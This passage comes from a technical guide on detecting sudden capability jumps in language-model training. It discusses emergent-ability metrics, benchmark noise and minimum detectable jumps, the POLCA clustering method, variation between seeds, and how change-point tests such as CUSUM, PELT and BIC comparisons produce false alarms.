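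Part of the BIG-Bench analysis used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared change). The score needs care when applied to training checkpoints because it depends heavily on which checkpoints were saved. A steady rise over 65,536 steps scores 16 with 17 evenly spaced checkpoints, but about 324 with 17 checkpoints saved at each doubling from step 1.

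Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image networks. As they enlarged a network that compresses and rebuilds images, its average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply. Requiring a network to classify several images correctly in a row had a similar effect. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities.

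Nearly all of this evidence compares finished models of different sizes. The p^L formula also applies to checkpoints from one run, but the finding that per-token scores improve smoothly doesn't apply to them.

### When only the complete answer counts

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is weak evidence of whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a related point about long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake can ruin the result. Often nobody knows how to break such a task into parts until someone has solved it, so there may be no obvious way to award partial credit.

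This reply is persuasive for safety. If a cyberattack succeeds only if all ten of its steps do, the danger rises sharply even if skill at each step rises slowly. The continuous metric is still useful because it might give warning of that rise. Wei agreed that such a metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task on writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a variant of the Brier score. The curve for a set of Persian questions became smooth, but the curves for arithmetic and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, still rose sharply.

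Similar evidence comes from within training runs. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Scores on MMLU and a Chinese exam stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create it. The change was not necessarily a jump, though, because they plotted scores against loss rather than steps and described the climb as gradual. Their checkpoints were also too far apart to show how scores changed within any 43-billion-token interval. Barez and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

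Continuous metrics also differ in how steadily they track learning. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring, across five model families. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options. The Brier score did no better, and accuracy did worse.

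The later stages of computing a multiple-choice score also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and during training the probability of the right one rises from 1% to 5% while that of the wrong one rises from 0.5% to 8%. The model is now five times as likely to write the right answer, yet its choice has flipped from right to wrong. The log-probability of the correct answer is a good measure of steady progress, but a researcher who wants to know when the model's choice will change also has to record the probabilities of the wrong options.

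### Whether rescaling can remove any jump

The right choice of scale can make any curve that always rises look smooth. Let S(t) be the score at step t, and let g map each score to the step at which the model reached it. Then g(S(t)) = t, which is a straight line. For example, replacing S with ln(S/(1 − S)) straightens the logistic curve centred on step 10,500. A different g can make a gentle slope look like a jump. Finding a scale on which learning looks smooth is therefore not evidence that it was smooth.

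If the score S(t) jumps from a to b without passing through the values between, any strictly increasing rescaling g preserves the discontinuity, because g(a) stays below g(b). If g is also continuous, it can't create a gap in an unbroken curve. It can still change the curve's steepness, because the slope after rescaling is g′(S) × S′(t), and g′(S) can be made as large or small as we like. A pass mark isn't this kind of rescaling, because it maps many different scores to the same value, and so it can turn a steady climb into a true jump.

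This theorem is of little help with real checkpoints because, for any rising list of scores, some continuous, strictly increasing g spaces them evenly. The logistic curve gave scores of 0.0%, 0.7%, 99.3% and 100% at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, which we could relabel as 0, 33, 67 and 100. We could do the same if the model had made the whole leap in a single step, so rescaling alone can't distinguish the two cases, and we would need more checkpoints inside the gap to do so.

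The objection is weaker against edit distance, which isn't a rescaling of exact match. Exact match gives 0 to both nonsense and an answer with one wrong digit, so no transformation of its scores can distinguish them. Edit distance adds the information needed to do so. The objection applies mainly to researchers who try one transformation after another on the same scores until the curve looks the way they expected.

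Using the same scale for every task allows some firm comparisons. If one skill goes from 30% to 70% in 100 steps and another takes 50,000 steps, the first is 500 times faster over that range on every strictly increasing scale. But even a standard scale, such as a logarithmic one, can make a jump in probability from 10% to 100% look like a continuation of earlier progress, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks just as large.

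### How averages hide jumps

Averaging scores across skills can hide jumps. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each in a single step, at times spread evenly over the run. Its average score rises in 100 steps of one point each, which looks like a straight line.

The average curve may contain almost no information about how fast each skill was learned. If every skill follows the same S-curve with a different onset, the variance of the average curve (the square of its spread in time) is the variance of a single rise plus the variance of the onsets. With onsets spread by 20,000 steps, the average curve has a spread of 20,000 steps if each skill takes about 100 steps to learn, and 20,616 if each takes 5,000. A fiftyfold difference in learning speed therefore changes the spread of the average curve by only 3%, which would be very hard to see in practice.

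*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on synthetic data, where the model learned different tokens in separate pulses. The overall loss curve depended largely on the timing of the pulses and much less on their shape. *EdgeBench* (2026) derives a similar result for systems that improve by working on a task. Progress on a single task has long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but under certain assumptions the average over many tasks approaches a smooth S-curve on a logarithmic time axis. Averaging over training runs can also hide jumps, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that runs differing only in their random seed can cluster into high and low scores.

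Averaging over questions also makes the effect of a threshold more gradual. A single multiple-choice question flips from wrong to right at once, but a benchmark jumps only if many questions flip at about the same time. Zhao describes a thresholded score as the probability that some underlying continuous score exceeds a cut-off. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ across questions, and all rise by v per step, the benchmark's transition width is 2.56σ/v steps. Doubling the spread in difficulty doubles the width, so a benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty is the most likely to jump.

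An average can stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hard ones fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, and the overall score rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to rise again.

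One hard question asked where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to ignore the "doesn't" and gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%, which is worse than random guessing. Some of the pattern may be an artefact of the sorting, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of those same smaller models. A question that the smaller models happened to get wrong would count as hard, and scores on it would seem to improve when larger models stopped making that mistake.

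A more targeted metric can reveal some hidden jumps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a score for how well a model uses earlier text, which is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. The subtraction removes much of the effect of the model's general skill at prediction. The score changes abruptly as induction heads form, while the total loss shows only a small bump. But a researcher has to know which skill to look for before designing such a score.

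### POLCA: searching for hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find jumps without naming the skills in advance. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights.

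The method first chooses directions by finding, at regular points in training, the one in which the loss curves most strongly, excluding those already chosen. In the arithmetic experiment, this gave 50 directions, one for every 200 steps.

Next, it estimates how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example. For an example x and a direction b, the main part of the estimate is:

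change in loss along b ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

If the loss on a token falls by 0.3 for each unit of movement along a direction b, and the weights move 0.2 units along b between two checkpoints, then b accounts for a fall of 0.06. A small correction allows for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a "projected loss" curve for each pair of example and direction.

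POLCA then discards directions along which the average projected loss rises. For each remaining direction, it also discards the tokens whose own projected loss rises. A clustering program groups the remaining curves by shape and discards outliers. Finally, the researchers date each curve's sharpest bend with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. If the average date for a cluster falls after the total loss has levelled off, they call it a hidden breakthrough.

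In the arithmetic experiment, a network with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers over 10,000 steps. Adding a column sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the column to its right. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered ordinary loss curves, the clusters separated the digits by position but didn't isolate the carrying skill, since at most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best cluster did. They also counted how many clusters had a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, and repeated the analysis with random directions.

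| Method | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Many clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In some clusters, the projected loss dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with a simple grammatical label.

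### What the clustering could find by chance

A method with this much freedom will find some patterns in almost any data. Discarding tokens whose projected loss rises leaves only falling curves, whether or not the model learned anything along that direction. On average, this filter removed 47% of tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in the English one, about the share it would remove if each token's projected loss rose or fell at random. The changes may not have been random, since movement along a direction can lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, but a falling curve by itself is weak evidence of learning.

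The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on arithmetic, where they already knew which tokens involved a carry. The 97% is the best result from many clusters across 50 directions, whereas they clustered the ordinary loss curves only once. Random directions reached 90% with the same number of attempts, so most of the improvement over 51% doesn't depend on choosing directions by curvature. For the English clusters, it would help to know how often a simple grammatical label could fit random groups of tokens of the same size.

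The rule for a hidden breakthrough has no minimum size, and the sharpest bend in a curve of pure noise would fall on average around step 5,000, late enough to count. Only 3% of the clusters from random directions had a hidden breakthrough, which is reassuring, but random directions aren't a perfect control. POLCA picks many of its directions because the loss curved strongly along them late in training, and this choice may favour late bends. Random directions also found the carrying skill almost as well as POLCA's did while showing few late breakthroughs, so finding that skill doesn't confirm that the late breakthroughs are real.

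Splitting a curve into components raises a deeper problem, similar to the one with rescaling, because any smooth curve S can be written as J + (S − J), where J is as abrupt as we like and S − J cancels its jumps. Sudden changes along single directions can therefore occur in a model whose behaviour changes gradually on every example. They may still reveal something about the mechanism, but a safety evaluator also needs to know whether the model's outputs changed suddenly.

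A stronger test would be to find the clusters using half of the examples and check whether the other half show bends at the same steps. Another would be to run the whole procedure on simulated gradual learning with realistic noise and count the false breakthroughs. Both would still need many checkpoints, because the slope at one checkpoint predicts the change in loss less accurately as the next checkpoint gets further away. The arithmetic analysis used a checkpoint every 20 steps.

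### A working rule

Reporting two metrics side by side is safest. One should be the thresholded metric closest to the harm in question, such as the share of cyberattack tasks that a model completes. The other should be continuous, such as the log-probability of a known solution or, if there are many valid solutions, the number of stages completed. If the first jumps while the second climbs steadily, the dangerous capability still appeared quickly, but the continuous metric may have given some warning. If both jump between the same two checkpoints, the threshold probably didn't cause the jump, although the spacing of the checkpoints or noise might have.

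Researchers should report both metrics for each item as well as on average. With 40 tasks, they can then see whether a 20-point rise means that eight tasks went from failure to success between one checkpoint and the next or that all 40 improved a little. For multiple-choice questions, keeping the probabilities of the wrong options is also useful.

Researchers should choose their metrics, and any rescaling of them, before looking at the curves. BIG-Bench alone has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. If noise made one in a thousand look abrupt, there would be 88 apparent jumps. A researcher who thinks of a better metric afterwards can still use it, but should say when she chose it and test it on a run she hasn't yet examined.

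## Measuring the noise before looking for a jump

A model that scores 50% at one checkpoint and 55% at the next may have learned something, or its score may have moved by chance. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know how much the score moves when the model learns nothing.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 500 questions on the same skill happen to be easier | Yes |
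| Sampling of answers | The model gives a different answer when asked again | Yes |
| Checkpoint noise | The last few batches push the model towards answering "yes" | Only in part |
| Data order | Another run reads the training text in a different order | Only in part |
| Random initialisation | Another run starts from different random weights | Only in part |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large pool, and splits the variance of a score into two parts:

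variance of the score = (V + A)/n

Here n is the number of independent questions, V is the variance across questions of the model's chance of success, and A is the average variance from sampling its answers. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and A is 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance comes from answer sampling. Asking every question K times divides A by K. On a multiple-choice test, a researcher can remove A by recording the probability of the correct option instead of a sampled answer.

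Miller advises against removing A by making the model always give its most likely answer. In the example above, this would triple V to 1/4. It also turns the score into a thresholded metric.

The formula is accurate only when the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that its true standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was about three times what the formula gives. The test is therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

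Checkpoint noise, data order and initialisation all change the weights, and one change in the weights can affect many questions at once. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions on a yes/no test. A model that drifts from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" gains 20 points, whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on a machine-written test of about 30,000 questions varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test.

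Questions share more of this variation on some tests than on others. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more pairs differed significantly than question and answer sampling could explain, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage.

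Wang also points out that a training curve can't reveal noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. A curve based on 100 questions could be smooth and still be 10 points away from the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

### The minimum detectable jump

The minimum detectable jump is the smallest jump that a given design would detect with a stated probability. If a model answers 500 independent questions at about 50% accuracy, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the next checkpoint answers a different 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points.

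At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 6.2 points. But a true jump of exactly 6.2 points would pass this test only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To detect a jump 80% of the time, its true size has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

minimum detectable jump = (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.2 ≈ 9 points

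Using the same questions at both checkpoints reduces the noise, because hard questions tend to stay hard and their difficulty cancels out. If a share f of the n questions flip between right and wrong, in either direction, the standard error of the difference is about √(f/n). Two unrelated sets of answers at 50% accuracy would differ in correctness on half the questions, which again gives 3.2 points. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, implies that f is typically about 25% at this accuracy. It should usually be lower for neighbouring checkpoints, which are more alike.

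Searching many intervals for a jump makes false positives likely. Pythia's 154 checkpoints have 153 intervals between them. At the 5% level, about four of those would show a significant rise even if the model learned nothing. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of intervals searched, so a rise must be larger to count as significant.

| Questions that flip (of 500) | One interval, chosen in advance | 19 intervals | 153 intervals |
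|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 points | 12.2 points | 14.0 points |
| 25% | 6.3 points | 8.6 points | 9.9 points |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 5.4 points | 6.3 points |

A researcher who also searches ten benchmarks has to divide the significance threshold by ten again. Even so, going from one interval to 153 raises the smallest detectable jump by less than 60%.

Sampling several answers per question can lower the minimum detectable jump considerably. If the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and don't change between checkpoints, then with one sampled answer per question, a third of the questions flip between right and wrong through answer sampling alone. The minimum detectable jump for a single interval is then 7.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 2.3 points.

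None of these figures include noise that moves many questions together. If this noise has a standard deviation of 1 point at each checkpoint, the minimum detectable jump can't fall below 4 points for one interval, or 6.3 points for 153 intervals, however many questions the test has.

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces this shared noise. Wang gives an example with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored on 500 software-engineering tasks. With paired questions, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging works well for comparing two runs, but less well for finding a jump within one run. Five checkpoints on either side of a suspected jump cover a much longer stretch of training than two neighbouring ones, so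 gradual learning adds more to the difference.

### How much benchmark scores vary between checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wanted to know which benchmarks are steady enough to guide decisions about training. They trained 20 models with about 1 billion parameters each, varying only the initial weights in ten of them and only the order of the data in the other ten. They evaluated checkpoints throughout each run and compared several kinds of noise.

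They settled on a definition that needs only one run. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores at the final n checkpoints, divided by their mean. For the OLMo 2 models, they used the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The table gives the noise as a percentage of the mean score.

| Benchmark | 1B model | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
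| MMLU (broad exam) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| MATH 500 (harder maths) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

These percentages are relative to the mean score. A standard deviation of 1 point is 2% of a mean score of 50% but half of a mean score of 2%, so small models look so noisy on maths partly because they score so low. To look for jumps, we have to convert the percentages back to points. If a model averages 60% with relative noise of 5%, its score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a jump between two single checkpoints has to be about 12 points to be detectable.

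A continuous metric can also make a small change easier to detect. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread of scores between different models by the noise. For small models on GSM8K, the ratio was 1.2 with accuracy and 7.0 with the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On MBPP, another programming test, the same change of metric raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

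*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the next generation of these models, used the method to choose its benchmarks. It measured noise over the final 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and, as a result, switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full test sets where possible. It also dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and favouring "no", and extra questions don't remove that kind of noise.

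Estimating the noise takes many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report that 20 are enough to come within 20% of the true value on most benchmarks, but this is optimistic because they treated the value from 30 checkpoints as the truth and drew their samples of 20 from the same 30. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, 20 new checkpoints would come that close only about 78% of the time.

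### Whether late noise can stand in for noise mid-training

A jump can happen at any point in a run, so noise measured at the end is useful only if it resembles noise earlier on. Heineman and colleagues found that late noise was closely related to noise over the whole run (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), and to noise from initialisation (0.82) and data order (0.86). They calculated these figures across benchmarks, so the figures show that a benchmark that is noisy at the end tends to be noisy throughout, but the amount of noise may still change during the run. If every benchmark were three times as noisy mid-training, the relationship could still be perfect.

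Scores are likely to be noisier in the middle of training than at the end. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so neighbouring late checkpoints have more similar weights. Sampling noise also peaks halfway up a rise. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points at 50% accuracy and 1.3 points at 90%.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models with new seeds, saving checkpoints at the same steps as the originals. They then measured how often a model's answers at each checkpoint matched its final answers, corrected for chance. Agreement stayed at about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then climbed until the end of training. This suggests that answers are less settled in the middle of a run, although some later changes must reflect real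 learning. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on how to weight benchmark questions, pools these runs assuming that variation between seeds is roughly constant throughout training, which the PolyPythias checkpoints could be used to test.

Heineman and colleagues' measure of noise over a whole run is useful here because an upward jump doesn't inflate it the way it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. They add up the size of every change in the score, up or down, and subtract the net rise, which cancels the rises and leaves twice the total of the falls. They then divide by the number of checkpoints. The measure does count real forgetting as noise, and it underestimates noise while the score is rising quickly, because falls are then rare.

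Noise is hard to measure on a log-spaced grid. A pure doubling grid over Pythia's 143,000 steps has only 18 checkpoints after step 0, so the "final 20" would include the whole run. One solution is to save short bursts of closely spaced checkpoints at several points in training, just to measure noise. If the noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, a short burst will underestimate it, and the same problem affects change-point methods.

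### What repeated runs change

Noise within one run is a poor guide to how much another run would differ. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained an existing model further, changing only the seed moved scores on a 1,000-question test by about twice as much as question sampling would. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights varied. Averaging over tasks can hide such differences. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model were within 0.5 points of each other, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

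Repeated runs help separate typical behavior from accidents, but averaging them can hide jumps, just as averaging over skills can. If 11 runs each go from 0% to 100% in a single step, with the first jumping at step 40,000 and another every 1,000 steps until step 50,000, their mean looks like a gradual rise. Their median goes from 0% to 100% at step 45,000, which correctly suggests a jump but hides that the runs jumped at different times. It's safest to plot every run separately.

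Another option is to shift the runs so that their onsets line up before averaging. This works if the onsets are accurate, but noisy onsets can make a gradual rise look steep. Suppose each run gains a steady 1 point per checkpoint, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and we define a run's onset as the first checkpoint where it scores above 50%. This definition tends to pick places where noise pushed the score down just before the onset and up at the onset. The average of the aligned runs therefore rises by about 4 points at the onset instead of 1. Adding more runs doesn't help, because the average converges on the wrong curve.

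One sign of this artefact is a dip just before the rise, about 1 point in this example. A better check is to date the onsets using half of the questions and plot the scores on the other half. This removes the bias from answer sampling, but not the bias from noise that moves both halves together.

### When some runs learn a skill and others don't

Runs can differ both in when they learn a skill and in whether they learn it at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment in which small networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 networks from different seeds at each of several sizes. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, with one group generalising well and another poorly. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20%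 also grew mostly gradually, although it rose sharply from two layers to three.

They also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters. To imitate separate runs with less compute, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the retrained models scored close to zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or above. The low-scoring group had failed to learn the answer format, so the results partly reflect whether the models learned the format rather than what they knew.

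The two peaks weren't just an effect of thresholded scoring. For addition, the researchers averaged the largest token loss in each answer over the test, and this continuous metric also had two peaks at the sizes where accuracy did. On MMLU with the 10% mixture, the loss on the correct answers had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the loss on ordinary training text had only one.

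These experiments varied model size and training data, not the number of steps, so they don't show how fast any run learned. Two peaks would appear if every run jumped at a random time and training stopped when only some had jumped, but also if successful runs improved gradually while the others got stuck. The addition networks had all finished learning their training data, which makes it less likely that the failed runs just needed a little longer, although in grokking, a network can generalise long after that point. Scores from intermediate checkpoints would distinguish these possibilities.

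### What a single run can support

A rise well above the minimum detectable jump in one run is good evidence that the run jumped, but much weaker evidence of how often such runs jump. If k independent runs all jump, we can be 95% confident that the true share of runs that jump is at least 0.05^(1/k), which is 5% for one run, 37% for three and 74% for ten. The same arithmetic applies to runs without a jump, so a single smooth run is compatible with jumps in up to 95% of runs.

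Evidence from similar models can narrow this down. Van der Wal and colleagues found that broad phases of learning were highly consistent across seeds, with accuracy improving most after about step 1,000 at every size. Only two of their 50 runs were outliers, and the loss spiked in both. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model (410 million parameters), so someone who trained that model once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

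The spacing between checkpoints also limits how precisely we can measure agreement between seeds. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and every 10,000 steps after that. Two runs could learn the same skill 9,000 steps apart and still appear to learn it at the same time. Similar curves at these checkpoints are good evidence that another run would reach a similar score by step 13,000, but weak evidence about whether it would improve suddenly.

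## Running change-point tests and knowing how they err

After choosing a metric and measuring its noise, a researcher can run a formal test for sudden change. Most of these tests look for a change point, a time at which a fitted statistical model switches level, slope or variance. A change point is only the best place to divide the data under the models the researcher tried, so it need not be a jump. If each of those models either switches suddenly or never changes, a gradual rise will appear as a sudden switch.

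### What each method fits

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, tests whether the average score changed once. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, give the usual form. Add up the first k of n scores, then subtract what they would add up to if each one equalled the overall average:

C_k = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k) − k × (average of all n scores)

If the scores vary around a single level, C_k stays near zero. If they switch to a higher level after checkpoint k, C_k falls well below zero. The test divides the largest absolute value of C_k by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. In a long series of independent scores, a result above about 1.36 is significant at the 5% level.

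Penalized segmentation allows any number of change points. It cuts the series into segments and chooses the cuts that minimize

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of change points

A segment's cost is usually the sum of squared distances between its scores and their average. The penalty β is added for each change point, because otherwise every checkpoint would become its own segment. The PELT algorithm finds the exact minimum of the total cost plus penalties, and saves time by discarding change points that can no longer be part of the best solution. The Python library ruptures offers PELT and a faster approximation, binary segmentation, which makes the best single cut and then repeats this on each piece.

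Broken-line regression fits two straight lines that meet:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the step at which the lines meet, and c is the change in slope. The method tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. It suits a curve that bends without jumping, like the decelerating loss of language models. A rounded bend is harder to date than a sharp one. *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (Vogt and Dette, 2018) develops a method for changes that begin gradually and shows that its accuracy depends on how smoothly they begin. For example, if a flat score starts to climb and gains 10 points over 10,000 steps, with noise of 1 point, a straight-line climb rises above the noise after 1,000 steps, while a climb that grows with the square of the time since onset takes about 3,200.

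In a hidden Markov model, each checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements and its own probabilities of moving to the other states. The fitting program searches for the states and probabilities that make the recorded measurements most likely.

The main smooth alternatives to a jump are the logistic curve and the Gaussian process. A logistic curve has four parameters: a starting level, a final level, a midpoint and a width. A Gaussian process is more flexible, requiring only that scores at nearby steps be similar, and its length scale sets how fast the similarity fades with distance. Both can closely approximate a jump, the logistic curve with a width close to zero and the Gaussian process with a very short length scale. To keep them smooth, a researcher has to set a minimum width or length scale.

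### A change point on a straight line

Suppose that ten evenly spaced checkpoints score 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1, with no noise at all. To choose between models, many researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For models with normally distributed errors, it is, apart from a constant,

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + (number of parameters) × ln n

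and lower is better. Splitting the ten points into two flat halves cuts the squared error from 1.02 to 0.25, which improves BIC by 14.2. The split adds two parameters, a second level and the position of the break, at a cost of 4.6. The net improvement is 9.6, which by a common rule of thumb is strong evidence for the break. If each level has to cover at least two points, BIC keeps improving all the way to five levels.

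| Model | Squared error | Improvement in BIC over one flat level |
|---|---|---|
| One flat level | 1.02 | 0 |
| Two flat levels | 0.25 | 9.6 |
| Three flat levels | 0.11 | 12.9 |
| Four flat levels | 0.06 | 14.2 |
| Five flat levels | 0.03 | 16.5 |
| Straight line | 0 | Unlimited |

The arithmetic is correct, but the scores did not jump. The comparison shows only that two flat levels describe a rising line better than one does. When we add a sloping line to the comparison, it wins easily. If the scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sloping line would typically beat the two levels by about 28.

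More checkpoints make this error worse. With 100 points on the same line, the improvement from a single break is about 129. The CUSUM statistic also grows, from 1.31 with ten points, just below the significance threshold of 1.36, to above the threshold with 11 points and 1.89 with 20. A very small p-value from a densely sampled curve may therefore only mean that the model learned something, not that it learned abruptly.

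Hidden Markov models also turn gradual change into steps. Hu and colleagues fitted them to 14 statistics of a network's weights, such as their average size and spread, and used BIC to choose the number of states. In one test, they fitted a model to 40 training runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled photographs. They describe this learning as smooth, and the overall size of the weights grew at every transition between states. The model still divided each run into distinct states, because it can only represent steady growth as a series of steps. These states can help compare runs, which was the study's main purpose, but they are not evidence of abrupt learning.

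### Other causes of false alarms

Many change-point programs take a list of scores and ignore the step numbers, so they treat all gaps between checkpoints as equal. On a log-spaced grid, this can create a change point or move one. For a steady rise over 65,536 steps with a checkpoint at each doubling, the best split into two flat levels improves BIC by 24, compared with 18 for 17 evenly spaced checkpoints. Where the supposed change falls also depends on the statistic used.

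| Statistic | Where it places the change |
|---|---|
| CUSUM | Between steps 4,096 and 8,192 |
| Best fit of two flat levels | Between steps 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Largest difference between the averages before and after | Between steps 32,768 and 65,536 |

All three dates are artefacts of the grid, since the score never changed its rate per step.

Autocorrelated noise, which carries over from one checkpoint to the next, also causes false alarms because it produces runs of high or low scores that look like changes in level. Grantham and colleagues give an example from climate science, where about half (0.53) of each year's deviation in global temperature carries over to the next. Other researchers had reported a surge in warming after a change in slope in 1974. Once the analysis allows for the carry-over, the surge is no longer significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be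 detectable. If checkpoint noise carried over at the same rate and a researcher ignored the carry-over, CUSUM would report a change in about 62% of long series that contain none, instead of 5%.

Researchers can also overcorrect for autocorrelation. If a smooth curve fits badly, its errors will be autocorrelated because the curve is wrong, and a researcher who treats all of that as noise can miss a real jump. Short bursts of closely spaced checkpoints give a better estimate of checkpoint noise than the errors around the curve.

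A third mistake is to pick the break by looking at the data and then test it as if it had been fixed in advance. For a break fixed at the midpoint of a long series, the 5% threshold for CUSUM is 0.98. When nothing has changed, the largest value over all possible breaks exceeds 0.98 about 29% of the time, so the proper threshold for a break chosen from the data is 1.36. An ordinary t-test on the scores before and after the most striking gap has the same flaw. Choosing the most striking of several benchmarks does too, and no table of critical values corrects for that choice.

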